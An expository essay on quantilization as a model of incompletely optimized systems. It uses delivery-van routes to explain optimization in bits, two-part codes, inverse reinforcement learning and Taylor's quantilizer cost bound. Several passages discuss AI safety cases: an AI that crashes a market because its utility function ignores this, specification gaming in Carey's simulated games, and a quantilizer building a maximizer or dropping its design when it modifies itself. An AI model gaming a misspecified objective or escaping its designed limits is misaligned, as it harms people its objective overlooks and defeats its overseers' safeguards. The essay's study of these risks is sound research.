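# Quantilization as a Model of Incompletely Optimized Systems

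## What does it mean to say what a system is optimized for?

A quantilizer ranks the possibilities by some objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, so its choice is good but not necessarily the best. Quantilization can also describe existing systems. Evolution, training and engineering produce systems that are far better than chance by some measure but short of the best possible, and one can describe such a system as if a quantilizer had picked it, whatever process actually produced it. This description matters mainly to people who want to infer what a finished system is optimized for. The vocabulary for that inference comes partly from mathematics and partly from a long discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

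### A route that is good but not the fastest

A delivery van can visit the addresses on its list in different orders. Each possible order is a *state*, one complete way the system could be. An *objective* is a function f that ranks the states from better to worse. For a van, the obvious objective is travel time, where less is better. The *argmin* of travel time is the route that takes the least time, while the minimum is the number of minutes it takes. When more is better, as with profit, the best state is the *argmax*. Either form can be converted to the other, because the route that minimizes travel time also maximizes the negative of travel time. Here, an *exact-optimum model* is a description of a system as the single best state, the argmax or argmin of some objective.

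*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) uses data from a routing competition that Amazon and MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics launched in 2021. For one van's round, a solver found a route that takes 172 minutes. Amazon's plan, which the driver followed, takes 177 minutes. A third route, similar to Amazon's, takes 174.5 minutes.

The 177-minute route does not minimize travel time, but it is faster than a random ordering of the addresses, which would send the van back and forth across the city. The route could be incompletely optimized for travel time, or completely optimized for something else. Drivers have reasons for leaving a computed route. A passage from Amazon's science blog, reproduced in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), mentions roads that are hard to navigate, bad traffic, parking, and stops that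 go conveniently together. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) likewise treats expert drivers' routes as a source of knowledge that the usual criteria of time and distance miss. Both explanations fit the route, and we can't tell from its travel time which is right.

### Counting the states that do at least as well

Percentages of travel time are a poor guide to how hard a result was to achieve. A 177-minute route takes only about 3 percent longer than a 172-minute one, but there may be one route between those times or ten million. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed using the share, q, of all states that rank at least as high on the objective as the one achieved. The smaller the share, the stronger the optimization. Since such shares soon become unwieldy, Yudkowsky takes the base-two logarithm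 of 1/q and measures optimization in bits, with each further bit halving the share. *Optimization*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which has log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits.

Suppose a van has ten stops, and one-way streets ensure that no two routes take exactly the same time. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If the driver's order is the hundredth fastest, then q = 100/3,628,800, and the route has log₂(36,288) ≈ 15.1 bits of optimization for travel time. The fastest route has 21.8 bits, which is the maximum for ten stops by this measure and less than seven bits more than the driver's route.

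The count treats every order as equally likely before anyone optimizes. That assumption is a *base distribution*, written γ, which is a distribution over the states in the absence of optimization and determines what counts as rare. Yudkowsky's definition allows any such measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, includes a base distribution from the start, so q becomes the probability of doing at least this well without optimization. A base distribution is necessary when there are infinitely many states, because simple counting no longer works.

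The choice of base distribution can matter a great deal. Suppose the ten addresses fall into two zones of five, and even the laziest driver finishes one zone before starting the other. Only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 orders do that. If the hundred fastest routes are all among them, the driver's route is now in the top 100 of 28,800, and its score falls from 15.1 bits to 8.2, though the route is the same. A figure in bits therefore means very little without a base distribution. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* went further and claimed that finding the default distribution is basically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a distribution that reflects this already contains most of what the measure was supposed to capture. The claim seems too strong, because once somebody states a base distribution the number is definite, and two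 people who disagree about it can at least see what they disagree about.

The measure also ignores how much better one state is than another. The second-best state gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or much worse. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that uses the sizes of these differences but does not find a satisfactory one.

### Description length and the two-part code

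Bits also measure the length of descriptions. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. The third looks random at first but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed, though much less than the first.

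The *description length* of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. The program's running time doesn't count. Short descriptions are rare because there are far fewer short programs than long strings (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An object with a description much shorter than itself is therefore seldom the result of chance.

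The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object, because one can write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of the program.

The constant hardly matters for long data, but it is enormous for a van's route. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the inventors of the measure, thought that reasonable languages might differ by hundreds of bits. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recall interpreters that filled several kilobytes and suggest constants of ten thousand to a hundred thousand bits, although they also mention a very terse language whose universal component John Tromp reduced to 425 bits. All of these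 figures far exceed the 21.8 bits of the best ten-stop route, so K(x) alone cannot settle a question about one short route. There is also no program that returns K(x) for every x, as Bédard proves. Grünwald advises choosing a more limited description language in which one can find the shortest description, and accepting that it will miss some regularities.

Grünwald's lopsided sequence shows how to describe something that is only partly regular. The description first states a model, which here is the set of 10,000-digit sequences with exactly 2,000 ones. Stating the number of ones takes about 14 bits. The description then gives the sequence's position in a list of that set, which takes about 7,213 bits. The total is roughly 7,230 bits instead of 10,000, plus a small fixed overhead for the instructions. A description that states a model and then picks out the actual case among those the model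 allows is called a *two-part code*. If the model is a finite set A that contains x, the length of the code is K(A) + log₂|A|. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) credits the scheme to Kolmogorov and describes the position of x within the set as noise, the part the model is not meant to explain.

A model can be too loose or too tight. If the model is the set of all 10,000-digit binary sequences, it takes very few bits to state, but giving the actual sequence's position in the set takes the full 10,000 bits. If the model is the set containing only the actual sequence, the position takes no bits, but the model has to include every accident of the data. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) calls the second kind of model "too specific" and recommends, among equally short descriptions, the one with the smallest first part, which is the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points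 out that other codes usually achieve a shorter total length than two-part codes like these. But two-part codes cleanly separate the pattern from the leftovers, which is worth a few extra bits to somebody who wants to know which pattern a system follows.

### The compression account

Every state is the best one for some objective. For whatever route the van drove, we can define an objective that gives that route a 1 and every other route a 0. That route is then the argmax and has the full 21.8 bits of optimization. If objectives defined this way counted, every system would be perfectly optimized for being in its actual state.

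Alex Altair addresses this difficulty in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) with an analogy to coin tosses. A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce twenty heads in a row as any other sequence of twenty tosses. Twenty heads still convince us that the coin is not fair, because "this coin always lands heads" is a simple hypothesis with a non-negligible prior probability. The hypothesis that a coin is rigged to produce one particular jumble of heads and tails would explain that jumble equally well, but it would have to specify every toss, so its prior is tiny. Altair suggests treating optimization the same way, using program length to measure simplicity.

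Bauwens and colleagues weigh improbability against complexity by multiplying an event's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity. An event of probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that takes 100 bits to describe then counts against chance as strongly as a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Applied to the van, this rule gives the made-to-measure objective no net gain. Stating the objective requires stating the route, which takes about 21.8 bits for a typical route and cancels the 21.8 bits of rarity that the objective provides.

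On the *compression account*, a system is optimized for the objective that yields the shortest description of it. The description includes the objective and whatever the objective leaves open. If this is no shorter than describing the system directly, the system is not optimized for that objective. Yudkowsky proposed an early form of this idea in 2008, when he wrote that a message about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should let the receiver compress the description of later events. Otherwise, he thought, there is no predictive benefit in treating the thing as an optimizer. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy have since developed related formal accounts.

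The account does not work for a single ten-stop round, because anyone who already has the map and the addresses can list the order of the stops in 22 bits, and no program that mentions travel time is that short. For a hundred rounds, the lists total about 2,180 bits. A program of, say, 500 bits that tries every order and prints the fastest would replace them all if the driver took the fastest route every time.

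In this example, the fastest route through a complicated city is simple only to someone who has a map of the city's travel times. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) argues that extreme solutions are also more likely to have low complexity in their own right, but only under certain circumstances, so we shouldn't assume that a good state must look simple by itself.

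### Was it optimized, for what, and does it optimize?

People often conflate whether a system was optimized, what it was optimized for, and whether it is itself an optimizer. A system can be highly optimized without optimizing anything. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. A route on a sheet of paper is another example.

Whether a system was optimized is largely a matter of how rare its state is under the base distribution. Rarity doesn't settle the question entirely. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Even when the state is clearly rare, it can be unclear what the system was optimized for. For example, travel time and distance rank most routes in much the same order, so a route that is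 excellent by one measure will usually be excellent by the other. The idea of a draw from the top fraction bears on both whether a system was optimized and what it was optimized for. It describes the system's state, so it can apply to a Corolla as well as to a driver.

Deciding whether something is an optimizer requires a different approach. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behaviour over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, called its basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If its current estimate is overwritten in the middle of the run, it still arrives at the same answer. A team of builders who put back a wall that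 somebody removed overnight also meets the definition, as does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A satellite does not, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

Flint contrasts his focus on robustness with Yudkowsky's focus on how improbable the final configuration is. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. It lists awkward cases such as a bottle cap, which keeps water inside a small region but which most people would not call an optimizer. Yudkowsky's count can be applied to a finished route, given only an objective and a base distribution. Flint's test needs a process that one can disturb, and a written list of ten addresses does not return to its original order after someone rearranges it.

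## Why does the exact-optimum model fail when optimization was incomplete?

Suppose ten houses stand in a row, a minute's drive apart, and a delivery van starts at house 1. The fastest route visits the houses in numerical order and takes nine minutes. The driver misses house 4, notices the leftover parcel at house 7, goes back to deliver it, and then delivers to the last three houses, which makes the whole trip 15 minutes.

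This is still a good route. A random order takes 37.5 minutes on average, and only 484 of the 3,628,800 possible orders take 15 minutes or less. The route therefore has log₂(3,628,800/484) ≈ 12.9 bits of optimization for travel time, out of a possible 21.8. But it does not minimize travel time, so a model that treats it as an exact optimum must either replace travel time with another objective or change it so that the detour becomes optimal.

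### One detour rules out the right objective

Treated as a probability model, an exact-optimum model gives the best state probability 1 and every other state probability 0. Suppose we are 99.9 percent sure that the driver minimizes travel time. When we see the detour, we multiply that 99.9 percent by the probability of the detour under that objective, which is zero. All of our belief then moves to objectives within the remaining 0.1 percent that make the detour optimal, however far-fetched they are. Ninety-nine perfect rounds beforehand would not have prevented this, because multiplying by zero would still give zero. The detour would also take infinitely many bits to encode under the travel-time model, because a state with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is infinite when p is zero.

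It is easy to find an objective that makes the driver's order optimal. One example is travel time plus a ten-minute penalty unless house 4 comes directly between houses 7 and 8. The numerical order then totals 19 minutes and the driver's order totals 15, which is the minimum. Operations researchers have a general method for this. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* mentions earlier work that takes a single tour and seeks the smallest change to the travel times that would make it optimal.

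Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's goals from its behaviour and represents them as a *reward function*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies algorithms that make a wrong assumption about how the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, depends on the reward. It proves that an algorithm that wrongly assumes the agent behaves optimally never infers a reward function with the right optimal policies. A popular alternative, the Boltzmann model, assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. An algorithm that uses this model gets the optimal policies right as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes.

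The theorem covers behaviour that is flawed for the agent's real goal but perfect for another one, which the algorithm then infers. It excludes behaviour that could not arise under the assumed model, such as the detour that has probability zero. Skalse and Abate also prove that even flawless behaviour does not reveal how the agent ranks the policies below the best. On the ten-house street, a perfect driver's behaviour fits any objective that ranks the numerical order first, however it ranks the other 3,628,799 orders.

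### The objective has to contain the flaws

Suppose a system's state x is the unique minimum of an objective f over a known finite set of states. A program can go through the set, compute f for each state, and print the state with the lowest value. The program has to include f, but the rest of it is the same for every f. So

K(x) ≤ K(f) + O(1),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and O(1) stands for the fixed number of bits that the search takes, however long it runs.

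The inequality also implies that if x takes many bits to describe, then any objective whose exact optimum is x takes about as many bits or more. Accidental flaws add many bits to the description of x because they follow no pattern that a program could use to shorten it.

Ten houses are too few to show this because the constant would outweigh everything else, so suppose the street has 2,000 houses. An absent-minded driver visits them in pairs, first houses 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, with an independent 50% chance of reversing each pair. About 500 pairs are reversed, and each reversal adds two minutes, so the round takes about 3,000 minutes instead of 1,999. A random order would take about 1.3 million minutes. Of the roughly 2¹⁹⁰⁵³ possible orders, fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ take 3,000 minutes or less, so the route has more than 14,000 bits of optimization for travel time.

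Describing this route exactly means recording 1,000 coin tosses, which takes close to 1,000 bits for nearly all sequences. By the inequality, any objective with exactly this route as its optimum also needs about 1,000 bits, up to the constant. Travel time on a straight street, by contrast, fits in a line of code. The extra bits record only the driver's lapses. The driver will have new lapses the next day, so the first day's objective will fail, and one that fits both days needs about 2,000 bits.

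### Every behaviour maximizes something

In the extreme case, there is no goal behind the behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows how to construct, for any agent, a utility function that the agent maximizes. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be a possible next action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour scores less. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes its own U.

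Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals because it will behave like a maximizer of expected utility. Everything behaves like a maximizer of some utility function, so without further assumptions this premise does not imply that the AI has goals. One such assumption is that utility depends only on the state of the world at a single moment. This would exclude some behaviour, such as repeatedly paying to go round in a circle, but it would not exclude any choice of delivery route, because there the state is already the whole route.

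A penalty on complicated objectives handles Shah's recipe as it handled the objective tailored to a van's route, because stating U requires stating the agent's entire behaviour. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world, scores the available actions with U, and selects the twitch.

The same penalty does not fix the exact-optimum model when a system is flawed. It only ranks objectives that fit, meaning those for which the behavior is exactly optimal, and the absent-minded driver's route is not optimal for travel time. The shortest objective that does fit is something like travel time plus a table of which house should come first in each of the 1,000 pairs. That is far shorter than a list of the houses in the order visited, which takes about 19,053 bits. If we used a compression account that allows only exact optima, we would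 therefore accept this objective and conclude that the driver was aiming at each of the 500 mistakes. We could keep travel time as the objective and list the mistakes separately as corrections, but then we would no longer be claiming that the route is optimal.

The penalty also cannot help for a more general reason. For any state x, the objective that gives x a 1 and everything else a 0 takes at most K(x) bits plus a constant to describe. By the inequality, no objective with x as its exact optimum can be much shorter. The shortest such objective therefore has length K(x), up to a constant, whether x is an excellent route or a useless one with a simple pattern, so its length measures only the state's complexity. Similarly, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that favouring simplicity when inferring human preferences does not exclude degenerate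 explanations of behaviour.

### Are optimal states simple?

Dingle and Hutter use the inequality in the opposite direction, to argue from simple problems to simple optima. They list the states from best to worst, so that x₁ is the optimum and xᵣ is the state with rank r, and show that

K(xᵣ | n) ≤ K(X | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + O(1).

Here X is the set of possible states, n is the size of the problem, and "| n" means that the program is given n as input. If the set and the objective are both simple, the optimum must be simple too. The worst state must also be simple, since its rank is the size of the set. Among strings of n binary digits scored by their number of 1s, the best string is all 1s and the worst is all 0s. In a less obvious example, RNA molecules fold into different structures depending on their sequence, and the structure that the most sequences fold into is the one with no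 bonds.

The bound is only an upper limit, and Dingle and Hutter give examples of both simple and complex optima. A simple problem can have an optimum that looks random, such as the first n binary digits of π. If we assign n people to n jobs using a table of random affinities, the table takes about n² bits and the best assignment typically takes about n log₂ n, so both are complex. But a complicated objective can have a trivial optimum. In one model of a magnet, every pair of particles tends to align, with a strength that varies from pair to pair. It takes many bits to list the strengths, but whatever they are, the best state is the one in which all the particles line up.

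The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments. The closest thing to evidence is Dingle's survey of biology, *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity*, which collects published cases in which efficient forms are also regular, including the branching of lungs and the symmetrical folds of model proteins, which are stable and fold fast. The survey also discusses an apparent counterexample. Among RNA molecules that bind to a particular target, the more complex structures seem to work better. Dingle answers that the target is complex, so the objective is too. This may be right, but one can say the same about any complicated organism, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute with examples.

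For incompletely optimized systems, the important term is the rank, r. The argument applies to states with r near 1, where the rank takes few bits to state. The absent-minded driver's route has a much larger rank. Swapping any 500 separate pairs of neighbouring houses gives a route of about 3,000 minutes, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to do that, so the rank has over 400 digits. The rank has no short description either, because a program could work out the route from it, and the route takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The route is in a minuscule top share of all orders but very far from the top in rank, and the argument gives no reason to expect such a state to be simple.

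Dingle and Hutter also argue that different problems share their optima more often than one would expect. If two objectives are random, the chance that the same state is best for both is 1/|X|, where X is the set of states. If both objectives are simple, their optima belong to the much smaller set S of simple states, and the chance rises to 1/|S|. Similarly, the chance that the best state for one objective is among the top r states for another rises from r/|X| to r/|S|.

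The number of simple states in a given problem is unknown, so the argument can predict the direction of an effect but not its size. It also assumes that every simple state is equally likely to be the optimum, but the best state for one objective can happen to be the worst for another. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, gives the example of the sphere, which loses the least heat for its volume and may also be the convex shape that packs least densely.

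If the argument is right, completing the optimization does not show what a system was optimized for. For example, the numerical order on the ten-house street minimizes time, distance and the number of U-turns.

### Optimal under the circumstances

A defender of the exact-optimum model could say that we have misjudged the driver's problem. Planning takes time, drivers don't know everything about a street, and some stops have requirements that a map doesn't show, so the 15-minute route may have been the best one available. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* makes the same allowance for Amazon's 177-minute route. Drivers or planners might say that this route is safer or easier to drive, which could justify the five extra minutes.

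This is often the right thing to say, but it can be said of any outcome. If we shrink the set of available routes until it contains only the one the driver took, that route is optimal for every objective. Dingle and Hutter do not analyse complicated constraints in detail, but they point out that imposing them is formally equivalent to restricting the set X. One can also build X into the objective by giving the worst possible score to everything outside it. Either way, if a system's flaws take 1,000 bits to describe, the objective and any constraints that turn those flaws into exact optima together take about 1,000 bits.

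A constraint explains the flaws if it takes much less space to state than the flaws take to list. For example, a driver who always goes to the nearest address still waiting for a parcel will sometimes leave a stop behind and have to come back for it. The rule takes one line to state and is enough to predict which stops the driver will leave behind tomorrow, so the resulting detours are not accidents. The effort of searching for a better route can explain flaws in the same way, provided that the search follows a short, definite procedure. If the driver instead starts from a random order and improves it for a minute, the result also depends on the random start, so an exact description has to include that start.

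A long constraint can also explain flaws if we have independent evidence for it. A list of the day's road closures might take thousands of bits and follow no pattern, but if the city published the list and the detours match it, we don't have to invent a preference for each detour. Limited information can explain flaws in the same way. If a parked lorry hid house 4 and a photograph shows the lorry, the driver's mistake was reasonable. But if the route itself is our only evidence that house 4 had to come after house 7, that constraint restates the mistake without explaining it.

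The Amazon routes contain both kinds of case. The data cover more than 6,000 rounds, and several teams found that drivers usually finish all the stops in one zone before starting on the next. This one rule accounts for much of what looks like wasted time. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* goes further and assumes that drivers minimize an unknown cost function, which it estimates from thousands of their routes. The number of weights in that function does not grow with the number of routes, so the weights cannot store every driver's quirks. The resulting model would have come second among the 48 finalists in Amazon's competition to predict how drivers would order their stops. But for the five extra minutes on one particular route, "safer" may be the true reason, and we cannot distinguish it from an excuse using that route alone.

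Even this successful model reproduces the drivers' choices only approximately. It starts from the premise that each route is optimal, but it then fits the weights by minimizing a loss, which penalizes routes that fall short of the optimum without ruling them out. Models of human decisions more generally are also approximate. Psychologists have found that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, so they are most impatient about short delays. These regularities are simple and have plenty of independent support, and adding them improves a model of behaviour. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, so some error will practically always remain.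 Under an exact-optimum model, a single unexplained detour can give the right objective a probability of zero.

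## What is a quantilizer, and what changes when it is used as a description?

Under the exact-optimum model, a driver who minimizes travel time has no chance of taking the 15-minute route on the ten-house street. We could instead describe the route as a random draw from the 484 orders that take 15 minutes or less, all equally likely. The route then has probability 1/484, and travel time can remain the objective. This description has the same form as a draw by a quantilizer, a type of AI system proposed for safety. Some properties of quantilizers carry over to the description, but the safety guarantee that motivated the proposal does not.

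### A draw from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. She proposed them as an alternative to the *expected utility maximizer*, an agent that always takes the action with the best average outcome. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes a quantilizer as choosing a random action from the top n percent of a distribution γ, sorted by expected utility.

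To build a quantilizer, we need a base distribution γ over actions, a utility function and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions from best to worst by expected utility, then goes down the ranking, adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. If only part of the last action's probability is needed to reach q, the action keeps only that part. The quantilizer discards everything lower in the ranking and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. It then draws an action at random from the resulting distribution.

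Suppose a van has ten possible routes, and γ is how often human drivers choose each of them. Utility depends only on travel time, and shorter is better. The last three columns show how often quantilizers with different values of q choose each route.

| Route | Expected minutes | γ | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 172 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 0% |
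| C | 174 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| D | 176 | 12% | 24% | 20% | 0% |
| E | 179 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| F | 182 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| G | 186 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| H | 191 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| I | 198 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| J | 210 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With q = 0.1, routes A, B and C make up 8 of the 10 percentage points, and the last 2 come from route D's 12. Dividing by 0.1 turns these into 10, 20, 50 and 20 percent. Route A is faster than route C, but C is still five times as likely, as it is among human drivers, because the ranking does not affect relative probabilities above the cut.

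With q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing, so it reproduces γ. With q = 0.01 or less, it always takes route A and is a maximizer. The average trip falls from 184.3 minutes under γ to 177.9 with q = 0.5, 173.6 with q = 0.1 and 170 with q = 0.01. The quantilizer never takes an eleventh route that has zero probability under γ, however small q is and even if that route is faster than all the others.

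### Why not take the best action?

The utility function may leave something out. In an example from the abstract of Taylor's paper, an agent has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would cause one if that paid best. A quantilizer is less likely to, if market-crashing strategies are rare under γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine, even though we haven't checked any individual apple.

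MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for an action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer might build a maximizer and delegate to it, because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer has no such incentive if this kind of delegation is very rare under γ.

### The cost bound

Taylor's guarantee follows from a limit on how far a quantilizer can depart from γ. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Then, for every action,

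Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Above the cut, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q. An action at the cut keeps at most its original probability γ(a) before the division by q, so Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Below the cut, Q(a) is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times as likely as γ to take any given action.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of action a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

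Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost under γ. The bound holds for any cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know what the utility function omits.

Suppose route A passes under a low bridge that does $1,000 of damage to the van. Human drivers take it 1 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $10. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is $100, exactly ten times as much, and the maximizer's is $1,000. If the bridge were on route D instead, the expected cost would rise only from $120 for human drivers to $200 for the quantilizer.

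Taylor also proved that a quantilizer maximizes expected utility when an agent's expected cost must be at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a particular action a and 0 to all others, so the agent can take a with probability at most γ(a)/q. The same reasoning applies to every action. Expected utility is therefore highest when the best action gets as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

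The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any agent that satisfies the bound, but other agents satisfy it too. For example, an agent that draws from the worst tenth of γ never takes any action with more than ten times its probability under γ. So a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* is not quite right to say that an agent can satisfy the bound only by being a quantilizer.

### Where the guarantee runs out

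MIRI's announcement says that the method depends strongly on the choice of γ. If human drivers hit the bridge every other day, a limit of ten times their average cost is a weak guarantee. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose the acceptable risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee as a lower bound on true performance, equal to the quantilizer's expected utility minus k/q, where k is the largest hidden loss we expect under γ. In the van example, let a minute be worth $10 and k be $10. The guaranteed limit on total cost is then $1,853 for γ itself, $1,799 with q = 0.5, $1,836 with q = 0.1 and $2,700 with q = 0.01. If we don't know k, we can't tell when lowering q has stopped helping.

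Taylor's second caveat concerns repeated decisions. Suppose route A is harmless once but causes a road to collapse if the van takes it two days in a row. Drivers who choose independently each day take it on both days with probability 0.01 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a fresh draw each day does so with probability 1 percent, a hundred times as often. If it instead draws from the top tenth of two-day plans, it does so at most ten times as often as the drivers, but the plan has to cover all the days that interact. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for sequences of decisions, with an unknown penalty in place of the general unknown cost.

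The third caveat is that ordinary actions may have very high or very low value. Suppose that, besides the bridge on route A, the slow route J takes the van past a customer who places an extra $200 order. Under γ, the expected gain is 5 percent of $200, or $10, which cancels the expected damage. The 0.1-quantilizer takes route A ten times as often and never takes route J, so it loses $100 on average, even though the hidden effects average zero under γ. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying γ gives any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either copying γ or maximizing, and a quantilizer in between does worse.

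Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, so a maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the robot game, using q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were only approximate, because they were neural networks that learned to imitate the top fraction of recorded games.

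*Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilization offers much over a model that generates outputs from γ, because a quantilizer more powerful than such a model is also more dangerous. The cost bound is consistent with this, since its factor of 1/q grows as optimization increases.

### From choosing an action to describing one

A designer chooses γ, q and the objective, and gets an action. To describe an existing system, we start from the finished state and work backwards. The model's probabilities represent what we cannot predict about the driver's route when we know only the objective and how well the driver did. The driver didn't draw a route from a list of 484, and the model doesn't require that anyone did.

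To estimate q from the system, let s be the share of the base distribution that does at least as well as the system. If γ is uniform, s for the 15-minute route is 484/3,628,800, or about one in 7,500. A quantilizer could have produced this route only if its q is at least s. As q rises above s, the quantilizer spreads its probability over more routes and gives less to this one. The best-fitting value is therefore q = s, which puts the system at the cut.

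This estimate slightly overstates how optimized the system is. If a quantilizer had made the draw, s would on average be only half of q, because the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top fraction, and the estimate would be too high by about 1.4 bits on average. When several systems come from the same process, the largest share among them sets the estimate, so one poor result can change it a lot. If a driver produces excellent routes for a month and then one no better than a random order, q rises to about a half, which is one bit of optimization. A top-fraction model with a fixed q gives zero probability to everything below the cut, just as an exact-optimum model gives zero to everything below the best.

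The base distribution γ also means something different in a description, where it represents what would have arisen without optimization. A designer wants γ to contain behaviour that is already safe and sensible, such as the actions of competent people. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. If γ is the distribution of their attempts, every draw from the top quarter makes coffee. If γ is a distribution of random motor commands, almost all of them achieve nothing, and q must be tiny before the robot does anything useful. The first γ is a much better basis for building a robot. But used as a description, it would make a robot that reliably makes coffee look barely optimized, because the distribution already includes the people's skill.

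The limit on probabilities still holds under the new interpretation. In a top-fraction model, no state is more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the model can shorten the description of a state by at most log₂(1/q) bits. The limit also applies to patterns unrelated to the objective. If one in a million random routes has some odd pattern, at most about 0.75 percent of routes in the model of the ten-house driver can have it. Finding the pattern in the driver's actual route would be a reason to suspect that the driver was also aiming at something else.

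Within the top set, a route's quality also makes no further difference to the model's predictions. If γ is uniform, the perfect nine-minute route is no more likely than the one with the detour. This makes the model testable. If q is 484/3,628,800, the driver should take the perfect route about once in 484 days. A driver who takes it nine days out of ten and occasionally misses a house does not fit the model, even if every route taken is in the top set.

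The safety guarantee does not apply here, because nothing ensures that γ is safe. The inequality for costs still holds, but it only limits the system's costs relative to those of whatever would have arisen without optimization. It also becomes very weak for highly optimized systems. The absent-minded driver's route along 2,000 houses has more than 14,000 bits of optimization, so the bound allows side effects more than 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the average for a random route.

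Some objections to quantilizers do not carry over either. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it modifies itself or builds another agent. That is a serious problem for an AI, but it does not affect the description of a finished route. Repetition still matters, because a month of routes that are each in the top tenth is not the same as a month whose total travel time is in the top tenth. The description therefore has to specify whether the state is one day's route or a month of them.

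### Quantilizers and limits on output

A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can choose only strategies describable in n bits, up to a constant number of bits.

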